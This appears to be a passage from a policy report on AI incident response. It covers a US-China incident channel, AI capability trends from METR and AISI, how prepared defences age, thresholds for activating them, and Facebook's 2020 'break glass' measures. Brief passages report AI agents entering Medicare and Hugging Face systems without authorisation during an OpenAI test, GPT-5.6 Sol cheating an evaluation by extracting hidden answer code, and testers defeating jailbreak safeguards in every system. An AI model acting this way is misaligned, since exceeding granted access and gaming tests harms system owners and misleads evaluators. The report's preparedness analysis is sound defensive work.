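An AI agent can enter systems in another country as easily as it entered Medicare's. If the two countries are rivals, the victim may mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

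InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the channel was announced without a starting date, and that the governments had not said which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said the two countries were still establishing the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) also describes it as planned. There is no public sign that anyone has used it.

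Experts disagree about the threshold for using the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare breach had happened in China, it would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold would produce many messages about minor events, but it would give the people at each end regular practice. With a high threshold, they might never have used the channel before a serious incident.

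Triolo also thinks both governments must first require their own companies to report serious incidents. The 2026 timelines support him. If the agents had entered a Chinese company on 11 July instead of Hugging Face, Washington could not have explained the intrusion before 20 July, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it. Until then, American officials could have said only that they were looking into it. That message still has some value if the two sides have already agreed to investigate before they retaliate.

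Each government will also hesitate to reveal what its most advanced models can do. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A fixed, minimal message would help. It would give the time, the systems affected, whether the activity has stopped and a contact for technical questions, but need not identify the model.

### Is ordinary cyber response enough?

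Many security professionals would say that organisations already have incident-response plans and need to follow them, not write separate ones for AI. The Hugging Face case is good evidence for this view. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and called in outside specialists, all of which a normal plan includes. OpenAI's report says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", though they do make attackers much more capable. With separate plans, responders may also waste the first hour arguing about which one applies.

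The objection is mostly right for victims. A hospital under attack needs the same contacts, backups and authority whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. With an agent, it mainly also needs to make decisions faster and to have its own model for analysing the logs, since hosted models may refuse to do it.

A normal incident plan is much less suitable for an AI developer, because it is designed for unauthorised activity by outsiders or disloyal employees. At OpenAI the activity came from a test of how well a model could hack, so signs of hacking were easy to dismiss as part of the test. A developer must contain copies of the model as well as machines and accounts, and recovery has to address what the model learnt. Investigators must also examine records of the model's reasoning, which an ordinary security team may never have seen. Somani and colleagues similarly regard firewalls and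 malware detection as essential but say they may not be enough, especially if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

The best arrangement is probably a single response plan with an AI supplement. OpenAI is doing roughly this by adding a misalignment procedure to its existing plan. A developer's supplement has to cover severity levels for its own agents' behaviour, the power to stop a run, the register of model copies and the conditions for a restart. A government's supplement can be shorter, but it needs a duty desk that developers know how to reach, people who can interpret a report about a model, and an agreed way to pass a warning abroad.

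## Which prepared defences age too fast

The same reserve could include a government duty desk's phone number, which may stay the same for years, and a list of the internet addresses an attacker is using, which can be out of date within days. A planner who knows why each part loses value can estimate how long it will last and whether upkeep will help.

### Four causes of ageing

Detectors age mainly because attackers adapt to them. A malware developer, for example, can keep changing a program until a scanner misses it. Data agreements hardly age in this way, because they give attackers nothing to test their changes against.

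Defences also age because AI models improve, even when nobody is trying to beat a particular defence. This is the main reason reserved compute and licensing rules go out of date. Last year's chips may not run this year's model, and developers learn to reach a dangerous ability with less computing than the licensing threshold assumes. Deepfake detectors also age this way, because new generators leave different traces.

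The systems that a reserve protects change too, and in 2026 they changed unusually fast. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"*, Google researchers found that the number of software flaws disclosed each month had doubled during the year. In October, Microsoft issued its largest update ever, for more than 1,400 flaws. If a hospital saved a clean copy of a server in September and restored it in November, it would bring back every flaw the October update had fixed on that machine. Changes in the protected systems are not the main cause of ageing for any of the four candidates, but they are probably the second for detectors, which have to recognise normal software, and for incident response, which depends on an accurate list of machines and their owners.

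Incident-response arrangements age mainly because people change jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the people on a contact list leave their posts each year, and a warning has to pass through three of them. After a year 80% of the entries still work, but the chance that all three do is 0.8³, or 51%. After two years it is 26%. Counting the working entries therefore overstates how likely a warning is to get through. If each post also has a backup with the same turnover, the chance rises to 88% after one year and 66% after two, but a reorganisation could remove a post and its backup together.

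### How fast models are improving

The research group METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs, not the time the model spends (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. In January, METR (2026) published estimates of how quickly this horizon doubles. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the same method to hacking tasks, mostly with a stricter standard of 80% success, and recalculates METR's figures at that standard.

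| Tasks and standard | Period or date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in task length over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 50% success | Since 2019 | 6.5 months | 3.6 times |
| Software, 50% success | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| Software, 80% success | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Hacking, 80% success | Estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Hacking, 80% success | Estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

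Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than both hacking trends predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster trend. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single earlier model is left out, but the longest horizons depend on just six tasks of eight hours or more.

The tests used to measure AI capabilities are also becoming less reliable. METR warns that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with the suite it introduced in January. Its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

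*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on some tasks is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker where success takes judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

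Progress may also be speeding up inside the AI companies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

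Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that all such figures exaggerate what models do in practice. Using data released by Google and OpenAI, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

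This is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of ordinary office work. It is less reassuring about attacks, because attackers can usually check automatically whether they have succeeded, for example by trying a stolen password. Progress on checkable tasks is therefore probably a better guide to attackers' progress than to a research department's, although most of these tests leave out the defenders that real targets have.

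The median model to lead Epoch AI's capabilities index has held first place for about seven weeks. An owner who promises to test a reserve against the current leader should therefore expect to do so roughly seven times a year. With quarterly tests, the leader will often have changed since the last one, though the new leader may be only slightly more capable.

### Why capability growth is not a decay rate

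A four-month doubling time does not imply a four-month half-life. If it did, δ in the value formula would be about 2.1, and very little would be worth preparing. The expected benefit of the example prototype, for instance, would fall from $34.6 million with a five-year half-life to about $4.5 million.

When the length of task that a model can complete doubles, how much value a defence loses depends on what it relies on. A bank that accepts only digitally signed payment instructions is as safe from a cloned voice after the doubling as before it. A detector that relies on a flaw in one video generator may lose nearly all its value when the next generator appears, even if general capability has barely changed.

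Defences also age for reasons other than AI progress. The Android malware detectors described earlier lost half their measured performance between early 2015 and early 2017, years before AI agents could carry out attacks. Over a similar period, a detector for Windows malware stayed much more accurate, so a single rate of AI progress can't explain both results.

Some defences have improved even as models became more capable. One example is the safeguards against universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safety rules on a wide range of requests. Computer Weekly, citing AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The safeguards only slowed the testers, who still got past them in every system they tried.

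AISI cautions that its doubling times don't show how well models would do against defended systems. The owner of a reserve can use the figures to decide how often to check it, but has to test it against a current attack to learn how much value it has lost.

### When the need and the obsolescence arrive together

A single new AI model can both create the need for a defence and defeat the stored one. The value formula does not account for this, because it treats ageing as gradual and unrelated to when the emergency happens.

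AISI had a similar experience in late 2026 with Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. But GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying, "It was solved the first time we used it." AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

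The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to alarms, and the machines lacked recent security patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost only $168.

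Zero Energy was a measuring tool rather than a defence. AISI can still use it to see when open-weight models catch up, but can no longer use it to measure how much better the next frontier model is at breaking in. The same result also affected other people's preparations. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to strengthen their defences, and Engadget reports that it told them to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

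A simple calculation shows what this does to a reserve. Suppose a defence keeps 80% of its original value on an ordinary day but only 20% just after a jump in capability. If nine in ten activations follow a jump, its expected value when someone activates it is:

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%

An owner who tests the defence on ordinary days will keep finding that it has 80% of its value, and will badly misjudge how it will perform in an emergency.

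The next table varies the share of activations that follow a jump and the value left after a jump. The value on an ordinary day is always 80%.

| Activations that follow a jump | 20% left after a jump | 50% left | 70% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 74% | 77% | 79% |
| 5 in 10 | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| 9 in 10 | 26% | 53% | 71% |

The timing of the emergency hardly matters if the defence holds up well after a jump, but routine upkeep can't help much if it doesn't. Suppose the owner refreshes the defence often enough to keep it at full value on ordinary days, but a jump still removes three-quarters of that value. The expected value at activation rises only from 26% to 32.5%. A design that keeps 40% after a jump would raise the expected value to 44% with no extra refreshing.

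The value formula needs a matching correction, but only for the extra loss from the jump, because its δ already covers ordinary ageing. A fall from 80% to 20% leaves a quarter of the value, so the average share of value left across all activations is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1, or 32.5%. Multiplying B by that share reduces the expected benefit of the prototype with a five-year half-life from $34.6 million to $11.2 million. If the prototype costs $20 million to build, the correction turns an expected gain of $14.6 million into an expected loss of $8.8 million.

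Nobody has measured what share of emergencies follow a jump in AI capability, and nine in ten may be too high for ordinary cybercrime. CISA found that attackers using tools like ARTEX relied on familiar techniques, so a defence against those techniques could keep most of its value. The share is probably higher for threats that exist only because a new model can do something earlier ones couldn't, and these are the threats for which governments most want defences in reserve.

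### Eleven components compared

The table lists eleven components, roughly from the fastest-ageing to the slowest. "Measured" means the half-life comes from test results, and "judged" means it is an estimate from the evidence in earlier sections. The refresh costs are also judged, except for the detectors' labelling time, which comes from the malware studies. A signature is a pattern that identifies one known attack tool or malicious file.

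| Component | Half-life without upkeep | Basis | Cost of refreshing | Value after a jump | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack signatures | Days to 3 months | Judged | Continuous work, or a paid feed | Mostly lost | Build when needed |
| Playbook tied to one model | 2–6 months | Judged | 2–5 staff days per new model | Mostly lost | Build when needed |
| Finished weights, deepfake detector | 6–18 months | Judged | New samples from every major generator | Mostly lost | Build when needed |
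| Dated test sets | 6–18 months | Judged | 1–3 staff days a month | Partly lost | Stage with refresh |
| Finished weights, Android malware detector | About 2 years | Measured | 6–156 days of labelling a year | Uncertain | Build when needed; keep the old one as a stopgap |
| Fixed compute thresholds | 1–3 years | Judged | 1–6 months of official work per change | Partly lost | Stage with refresh |
| Training pipelines | 1–3 years | Judged | 5–15 staff days a year | Mostly kept | Stage with refresh |
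| Contact networks | 1–3 years | Judged | 4–8 staff days a year | Kept | Stage with refresh |
| Purchased chips | 2–5 years | Judged | Most of the original price | Partly lost | Rent when needed, unless they have daily work |
| Data agreements | 3–7 years | Judged | 2–5 staff days a year | Kept | Stage |
| Legal authority | 5–15 years | Judged | A vote when it expires | Mostly kept | Stage |

Only one of the half-lives is measured, and it is for phone malware from before 2019. A planner should treat the others as starting points and replace them with results from testing the actual reserve.

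If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, it halves in under eight months. A compute threshold lasts longer because the largest training runs, which tend to produce the most capable models, stay above it. The judged range for test sets reflects how quickly METR's suite reached its limit. A set for testing detectors may last somewhat longer, since old malware remains in circulation, but it can't test how a detector handles the newest attacks.

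Even a wide range of estimates for a component's half-life is often enough to decide whether to store it. On the inputs used earlier, with one need every ten years and a 5% discount rate, an unrefreshed component gives 5% of the benefit of one that never ages if its half-life is three months, 18% if it is one year, and 68% if it is ten years. Attack signatures would have to last many times longer than estimated to be worth storing, while a data agreement would be worth having even if it lasted only two years.

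The verdicts on detectors and chips are less certain. Windows malware seems to have changed slowly, and an organisation facing malware like that could reasonably keep a finished detector and update it. Chips that do useful everyday work between emergencies pay for themselves, so how quickly they age matters less.

A defence that is quick to update can still take a lot of work to maintain if it needs updating often. Updating a playbook for one new model takes only two to five staff days, but if the leading model changes seven times a year, each playbook needs 14 to 35 staff days of updates a year. A general playbook with a short page of settings for the current model would avoid most of that work.

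### Storing the framework and supplying the contents late

The table suggests storing the parts of a defence that stay the same whatever the attack, such as agreements, training software and legal powers, and leaving the samples, signatures and choice of model until the emergency, because they age faster.

Some evidence supports this. Hugging Face could use a model released weeks earlier because it already had the machines and staff to run it. After the Zero Energy result, NCSC's Peter Haigh said that the "tools, standards and frameworks" for protecting the UK from AI-powered attacks already exist, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. His advice included closing flaws within hours, keeping tested backups and practising incident response, and he acknowledged that none of it was new.

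Haigh's remark also shows a limit of the rule. He was urging organisations to put these measures in place, and a framework that exists only as guidance does not protect a network. The rule works only if the owner has already built the framework and can get the contents quickly enough.

Speed matters most when an attack does much of its damage early. Suppose the damage still to come halves every H weeks, so that the share remaining after t weeks is 2^(−t/H). A detector built on a stored framework takes five weeks to fine-tune and then prevents 80% of the remaining damage. An old finished detector prevents only 20% but works from the first day. The table shows the share of all damage that each choice prevents.

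| How fast the damage falls | Framework only | Old detector only | Old detector, then the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 2 weeks | 14% | 20% | 31% |
| Halves every 8 weeks | 52% | 20% | 59% |

If the damage halves in less than two and a half weeks, the out-of-date detector is better than the framework alone. An owner who can afford both should keep both, unless the old detector raises so many false alarms that it takes staff away from building the new one.

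Waiting for a threat to appear before updating a defence fails when one success is enough for the attacker. Suppose a DNA company waits for the first order for DNA encoding an AI-redesigned toxin before it updates its screening software. If the old software misses that order, the customer may already have what they need to cause harm, and the update can only stop the next attempt. The screening companies were therefore right to install patches before anyone was known to have attempted such an order. Defences against threats like this have to be up to date and in use all the time, however quickly they age.

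Preparing a framework in advance and adding the contents later fails when the contents take longer to make than the framework. AISI could probably reuse much of Zero Energy's software for its next test, but designing a network that is hard for the newest models may again take months. A framework can also become obsolete, as similarity-based DNA screening may when protein-design tools improve.

When fixes or information specific to an attack can't arrive in time, a crude measure that needs neither may be the best defence to have ready. On 20 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, announced that an emergency update for two serious flaws was coming. The fixes came out the next day, but as the Center for AI Safety describes, many site owners, including governments, took their sites offline as a precaution. The internet company Cloudflare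 then detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. An owner who has decided beforehand which services can go offline, and for how long, can take them down without knowing anything about the attack.

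## Keeping a reserve current, switching it on and switching it off

A website owner who has decided which services to take offline in an emergency still has to keep that list correct, recognise when to use it, and judge when it is safe to bring the services back. Every defence held in reserve likewise needs upkeep and decisions about when to switch it on and off.

### A maintenance routine

Each defence needs one named person responsible for its condition, and a deputy. It also needs its own budget line, because upkeep paid for from a general security budget competes with current incidents for money and will probably lose. If nobody will fund the line, the organisation should retire the defence.

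The expiry date can come from the half-life. If the half-life is H and the defence must keep at least a share m of its original value, it expires after:

H × log₂(1/m)

With m set at 70%, a defence expires after just over half its half-life, which is about three months if the half-life is six months and a year if it is two years. Staff may still use an expired defence in an emergency, but whoever activates it should know when it last passed a test.

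The scheduled test should use attacks from the past few weeks and a pass mark that managers set beforehand. For example, a detector might have to catch 60% of last month's samples with no more than 200 false alarms a day. The owner should add a test whenever a much more capable model appears, since these releases will usually fall between scheduled tests.

A reasonable rule is to retire a defence after it fails two tests in a row. Suppose a working detector fails one test in ten because of unlucky samples, and a worn-out one fails nine in ten. Retiring detectors after one failure would discard 10% of the working ones at every test. Retiring them after two would discard only 1% and still remove 81% of the worn-out ones. The second test needs fresh samples and should follow within weeks, after the owner has tried to repair the defence. Once a defence is retired, staff must remove it from every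 plan that relies on it.

### What an unannounced drill reveals

A discussion exercise can reveal disagreements about law and authority, as the 2024 tabletop exercise on reserve computing did. But when a participant says they would call the duty desk, the exercise doesn't test whether anyone would answer.

An unannounced drill tests whether a reserve can be switched on when needed. The organiser sends a mock alert at three in the morning and times each step. The drill shows whether the phone number still works, whether the deputy can log in, whether the stored model loads on the current machines, and whether the person on duty will stop a valuable job. A few senior people should know about the drill so that they can call it off if a real incident begins.

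One drill is not enough to reliably find an intermittent fault. If a night-time call fails one time in five, quarterly drills have a 59% chance of exposing the problem within a year, and monthly drills have a 93% chance.

American national exercises are much larger and planned long in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* describes how the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs one every two years, with thousands of participants. The current exercise, on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, began in April 2026 and will end in 2027. FEMA cancelled most of the 2020 exercise, on cybersecurity, because it was busy with COVID-19. That was understandable, but an attacker won't wait until staff are free, and a drill on a busy day would show how well they cope.

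Large exercises may also fail to prepare people for a different kind of emergency. The government held two big exercises on terrorist attacks before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but was still largely unprepared for the storm.

### Fixing what the drill finds

A drill has little value if nobody fixes the faults it reveals. *National Preparedness* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that FEMA had no formal way to track corrective actions after disasters and had completed reviews for only 29% of those from 2017 to 2019. The audit looked at real disasters, but the Congressional Research Service applies its finding to national exercises too, and warns that the benefits of those exercises may be lost.

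FEMA responded with guidance on which reviews to complete first, and in June 2022 it launched a tracking system. GAO then closed the recommendation, saying that the system should let staff manage problems if they use it fully. GAO did not say that FEMA now fixes more problems. It also describes the system as a record for major disasters, so it is unclear how well the system covers exercises. Outsiders can't check because the results of the national exercises are not public.

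GAO had raised the same problem for exercises in 2009. By January 2012, FEMA was reporting that White House security staff had committed to tracking corrective actions from exercises for senior officials. That September, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that FEMA had not given clear guidance on tracking the actions assigned to it (DHS OIG, 2012). In a further audit, GAO called for regular reports on corrective actions from national exercises.

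The owner of an AI reserve should therefore assign each fault to a named person, set a deadline for fixing it, and close the fault only when a later drill shows that the repair works.

### When to activate

A **trigger** is a condition, written down in advance, that starts or permits activation. To set one, the owner needs to know how likely a threat must be before activation is worthwhile.

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C the cost of a needless activation, and L the extra loss from failing to act when the threat is real. Activating has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the owner regrets it only if there is no threat. Holding back has an expected cost of pL. Activation is the better choice when:

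pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the owner should act when:

**p > C/(C + L)**

If a needless activation costs $1 million and failing to act costs $50 million (L), the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. L includes only the damage that activation would prevent, so activating a stale defence requires stronger evidence. If the defence prevents only 26% of that damage, as in the earlier example of a jump in capability, L falls to $13 million and the threshold rises to about 7%.

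The next step is to work out p from an alarm. Suppose the probability of a threat in any week is 0.1%, and an indicator catches 95% of threats but gives a false alarm in 2% of quiet weeks. By the base-rate formula used earlier for detectors, the probability that any one alarm is real is:

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.5%

This is above the 2% threshold for the fresh defence but below the 7% threshold for the stale one. Acting on a single alarm makes sense only when L is at least 21 times C.

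If a second, independent indicator with the same error rates also gives an alarm, both error rates apply twice:

(0.001 × 0.95²) / (0.001 × 0.95² + 0.999 × 0.02²) ≈ 69%

If the second indicator does not trigger, the probability falls to about 0.24%. When a second reading will be available within hours, it may be worth waiting for it before taking the most expensive steps. Minor steps, such as waking an engineer and loading the model, are justified at a much lower probability and can start at the first alarm.

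### When the alarms are not independent

Two detectors trained on the same data may both mistake a routine software update for an attack, and two agencies may pass on the same mistaken report. In the table, the first indicator has already given an alarm. The rows differ in how often the second indicator also gives a false alarm when the first has given one. In every row but the last, the second catches 95% of the threats that the first catches.

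| How often a second false alarm follows the first | Probability that the threat is real after two alarms | Smallest L that justifies activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 69% | 0.44 × C |
| 10% | 31% | 2.2 × C |
| 50% | 8% | 11 × C |
| Always (the indicators are copies) | 4.5% | 21 × C |

Even a modest link between the indicators removes much of the value of the second alarm. The owner can check old records for such a link. Independent indicators with these error rates would both give false alarms in the same quiet week about once in 2,500 weeks, or 48 years. If that has happened twice in three years, the owner should not treat them as independent.

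The same rule can guide the decision to switch a defence off. C is then the cost of keeping it on for another week, and L is the damage that could follow if the owner switches it off while the threat remains. But an indicator may show less activity only because the defence is working.

### Facebook's "break glass" measures

The best-documented case of switching a reserve on and off comes from Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta. For the US election of 3 November 2020, its civic integrity team prepared 63 temporary "break glass" measures to slow the spread of harmful posts. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) explains the 12 whose details are known. Jackson helped to investigate social media for the House committee on the attack of 6 January 2021, and co-wrote a leaked memo on the subject. The full list was still not public when he wrote.

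Some of the measures reduced a post's visibility in proportion to the probability, estimated by Facebook's software, that the post broke the rules. Others favoured reliable news publishers or slowed the growth of political groups. The table covers five measures from first use to final withdrawal.

| Measure | Switched on | Withdrawn | Restored | Withdrawn again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | 4 October | Kept | – | – |
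| Slow the spread of links from unfamiliar sites | 9 October | 10 December | – | – |
| Demote posts likely to incite violence | 26 October | 3 December | After the 6 January attack | 25 January |
| Demote posts with keywords about voter fraud | 5 November | 30 November | 6 January, for different false claims | 30 January |
| Demote unreliable news and promote reliable news | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January | 16 February |

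The election passed fairly calmly, but false claims that Donald Trump had been cheated of victory then spread through groups called "Stop the Steal". According to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021), the first group had more than 360,000 members when Facebook removed it on 5 November. Supporters moved to other groups, which kept growing even after Facebook cut its daily limit on invitations from 100 per member to 30.

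By early December, Facebook's metrics for violent incitement had returned to their pre-election levels, and the company began withdrawing its emergency measures. Many of those measures had still been on when the metrics were recorded, so Facebook could not tell from them what would happen once the measures were off. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Facebook to keep its protections until the Georgia runoff on 5 January, but the company decided that a state election did not qualify. It also switched off three measures early by mistake and left them off. In the same weeks, it broke up the civic integrity team that had designed the reserve.

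Accounts of the withdrawal differ. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cites an internal spreadsheet showing that Facebook rolled back as many as 22 measures, while House investigators counted at least 34. Michigan Public reports that the limits on invitations stayed in place, but the investigators found that Facebook lifted them on 16 December. After rioters broke into the Capitol on 6 January, Facebook restored many of the measures within days.

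### What the reviews found

Facebook's internal review blamed the company's approach more than the timing of the withdrawal. Fortune (2021) quotes its conclusion that an "early focus on individual violations" had hidden the harm done by the wider network. Just 0.3% of members had sent 30% of the invitations to Stop the Steal groups. Facebook's rules targeted fake accounts, but these were mostly real people using their own names. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* reports that the reviewers admitted it was very hard at the time to tell an organised campaign from frightened people expressing their views.

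Facebook rejects the claim that the withdrawal caused the attack. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told NPR that the measures the company needed had stayed in place well into February. The dates in the table don't support his statement for every measure, although some restrictions on groups remained throughout.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, says the company put growth ahead of safety. The House investigators, writing in Just Security, found that bold measures were more likely to meet political resistance than openly financial resistance. Both pressures can affect the person who decides whether to withdraw a defence, so that person should not be responsible for growth or political relations.

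Outside researchers and Meta employees tried to measure the effects in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), which tracked about a billion posts that American adults had shared. Daily views of widely shared misinformation fell from about 50 million in July to almost none just before the election. Views jumped the day after the election, fell again in late November, and rose in December as Facebook withdrew the measures.

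The pattern suggests that the measures worked but doesn't prove it. The decline had started in the summer, well before most of the measures. The academic researchers asked Meta for details of the measures but didn't get them. David Lazer told Northeastern University that a collapse to near zero was unlikely to have happened by itself, but that Facebook had changed so many things at once that "we can't really say which one of them mattered".

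*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% while Facebook's emergency measures were probably having an effect. It also showed how an unrecorded activation can mislead researchers. An earlier experiment had compared Facebook's normal feed with one in date order, without reporting that the emergency measures had changed the normal feed during the test. Some of the effect attributed to the everyday algorithm may therefore have come from those measures.

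Reducing exposure to untrustworthy sources may not have changed many people's views. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* reports an experiment that cut consenting users' exposure to these sources by about 70%, with no measurable effect on a range of outcomes chosen in advance. The experiment didn't test whether slowing the growth of groups makes violence harder to organise, which was the more urgent question in December 2020.

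Facebook should have tied the withdrawal of its measures to the transfer of power on 20 January instead of to the election. It phased some out over about ten days, but several at the same time. Withdrawing them one at a time, and pausing when misinformation rose, would have been safer and would have shown which ones mattered.

Four years later Meta had the opposite problem during riots in Britain, which began on 30 July 2024 after false claims about the identity of a 17-year-old who had murdered three girls. According to the Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), Meta activated its crisis protocol in August and then designated the UK a high-risk location, which allows stricter moderation, on 6 August, the day before the riots ended. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called both steps too late. It recommended a short list of core criteria that would be enough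 to activate the protocol immediately, without staff first debating the whole situation.

### Emergency measures that stay in force

An emergency measure can outlast its emergency because it stays on until someone decides to switch it off. The usual safeguard is an automatic end date, with renewal only by someone outside the team that runs the measure. Expiry dates in statutes have a mixed record, as the Patriot Act showed, and renewal can become routine.

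Automatic expiry can also remove a useful measure. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist estimated that limiting the spread of posts reshared through long chains of users would cut political misinformation in links by 25% and halve it in photos. Some staff wanted to make the emergency version of this limit permanent. Facebook refused because the limit also reduced the reach of harmless posts. A measure that seems worth keeping should go through the normal process for permanent rules, with evidence of its drawbacks as well as its benefits.

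A public log of each activation, with its reason, dates and effects, would help outsiders challenge a measure that stays on too long. Without such a log, researchers still can't say which of Facebook's measures worked, though the case doesn't show that a log would have changed the company's decisions.

### A leaked detector

An attacker who steals a stored detector can test malware against it without the owner seeing, changing the program until the detector no longer flags it. If each altered version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 500 versions has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works.

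The main safeguard is to keep the weights on the owner's machines and give outsiders no access before activation. After activation, the owner can limit how many items each account may check and return only a yes or no instead of a score. At 20 checks a day, the same attacker would have an 18% chance of success each day, though opening more accounts would raise that chance. A second detector that relies on different features and is never exposed gives some protection if the first one leaks. The owner should treat a leak as a failed test and retrain the detector at once.

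These limits will probably slow attackers, since malware developers already use public scanners to refine their code. But Stop the Steal organisers avoided Facebook's automatic scanning by choosing their words carefully, even though they apparently had no copy of the software. The studies of drift described earlier don't measure how much longer a private detector lasts.

### A reserve as an excuse

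Managers who believe they have a good reserve may put off fixing software flaws or training staff. If that neglect doubles the number of successful attacks, the reserve must prevent half the damage from each attack to leave the organisation no worse off. If the reserve prevents only 26%, the organisation would suffer 48% more damage than if it had never built one.

American emergency preparedness money has been spent unevenly, although this doesn't show that reserves cause neglect. GAO found that from 2013 to 2018 states and other recipients spent almost 90% of FEMA's preparedness grants on response, preventing terrorism and capabilities that serve every purpose. They spent much less on protection, recovery and reducing damage in advance. Cybersecurity, which FEMA counts under protection, had consistently been among the capabilities they rated lowest since 2013. FEMA had encouraged them to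 address the known gaps but did not restrict how they used the grants for these capabilities.

That experience suggests encouragement is a weak safeguard. A stronger one is a minimum budget for prevention that can't be moved into the reserve. Managers should also report the number of serious flaws still unpatched alongside the date of the reserve's last successful test. There is little direct evidence that either step works, but both would make neglect easier to see before an attack.
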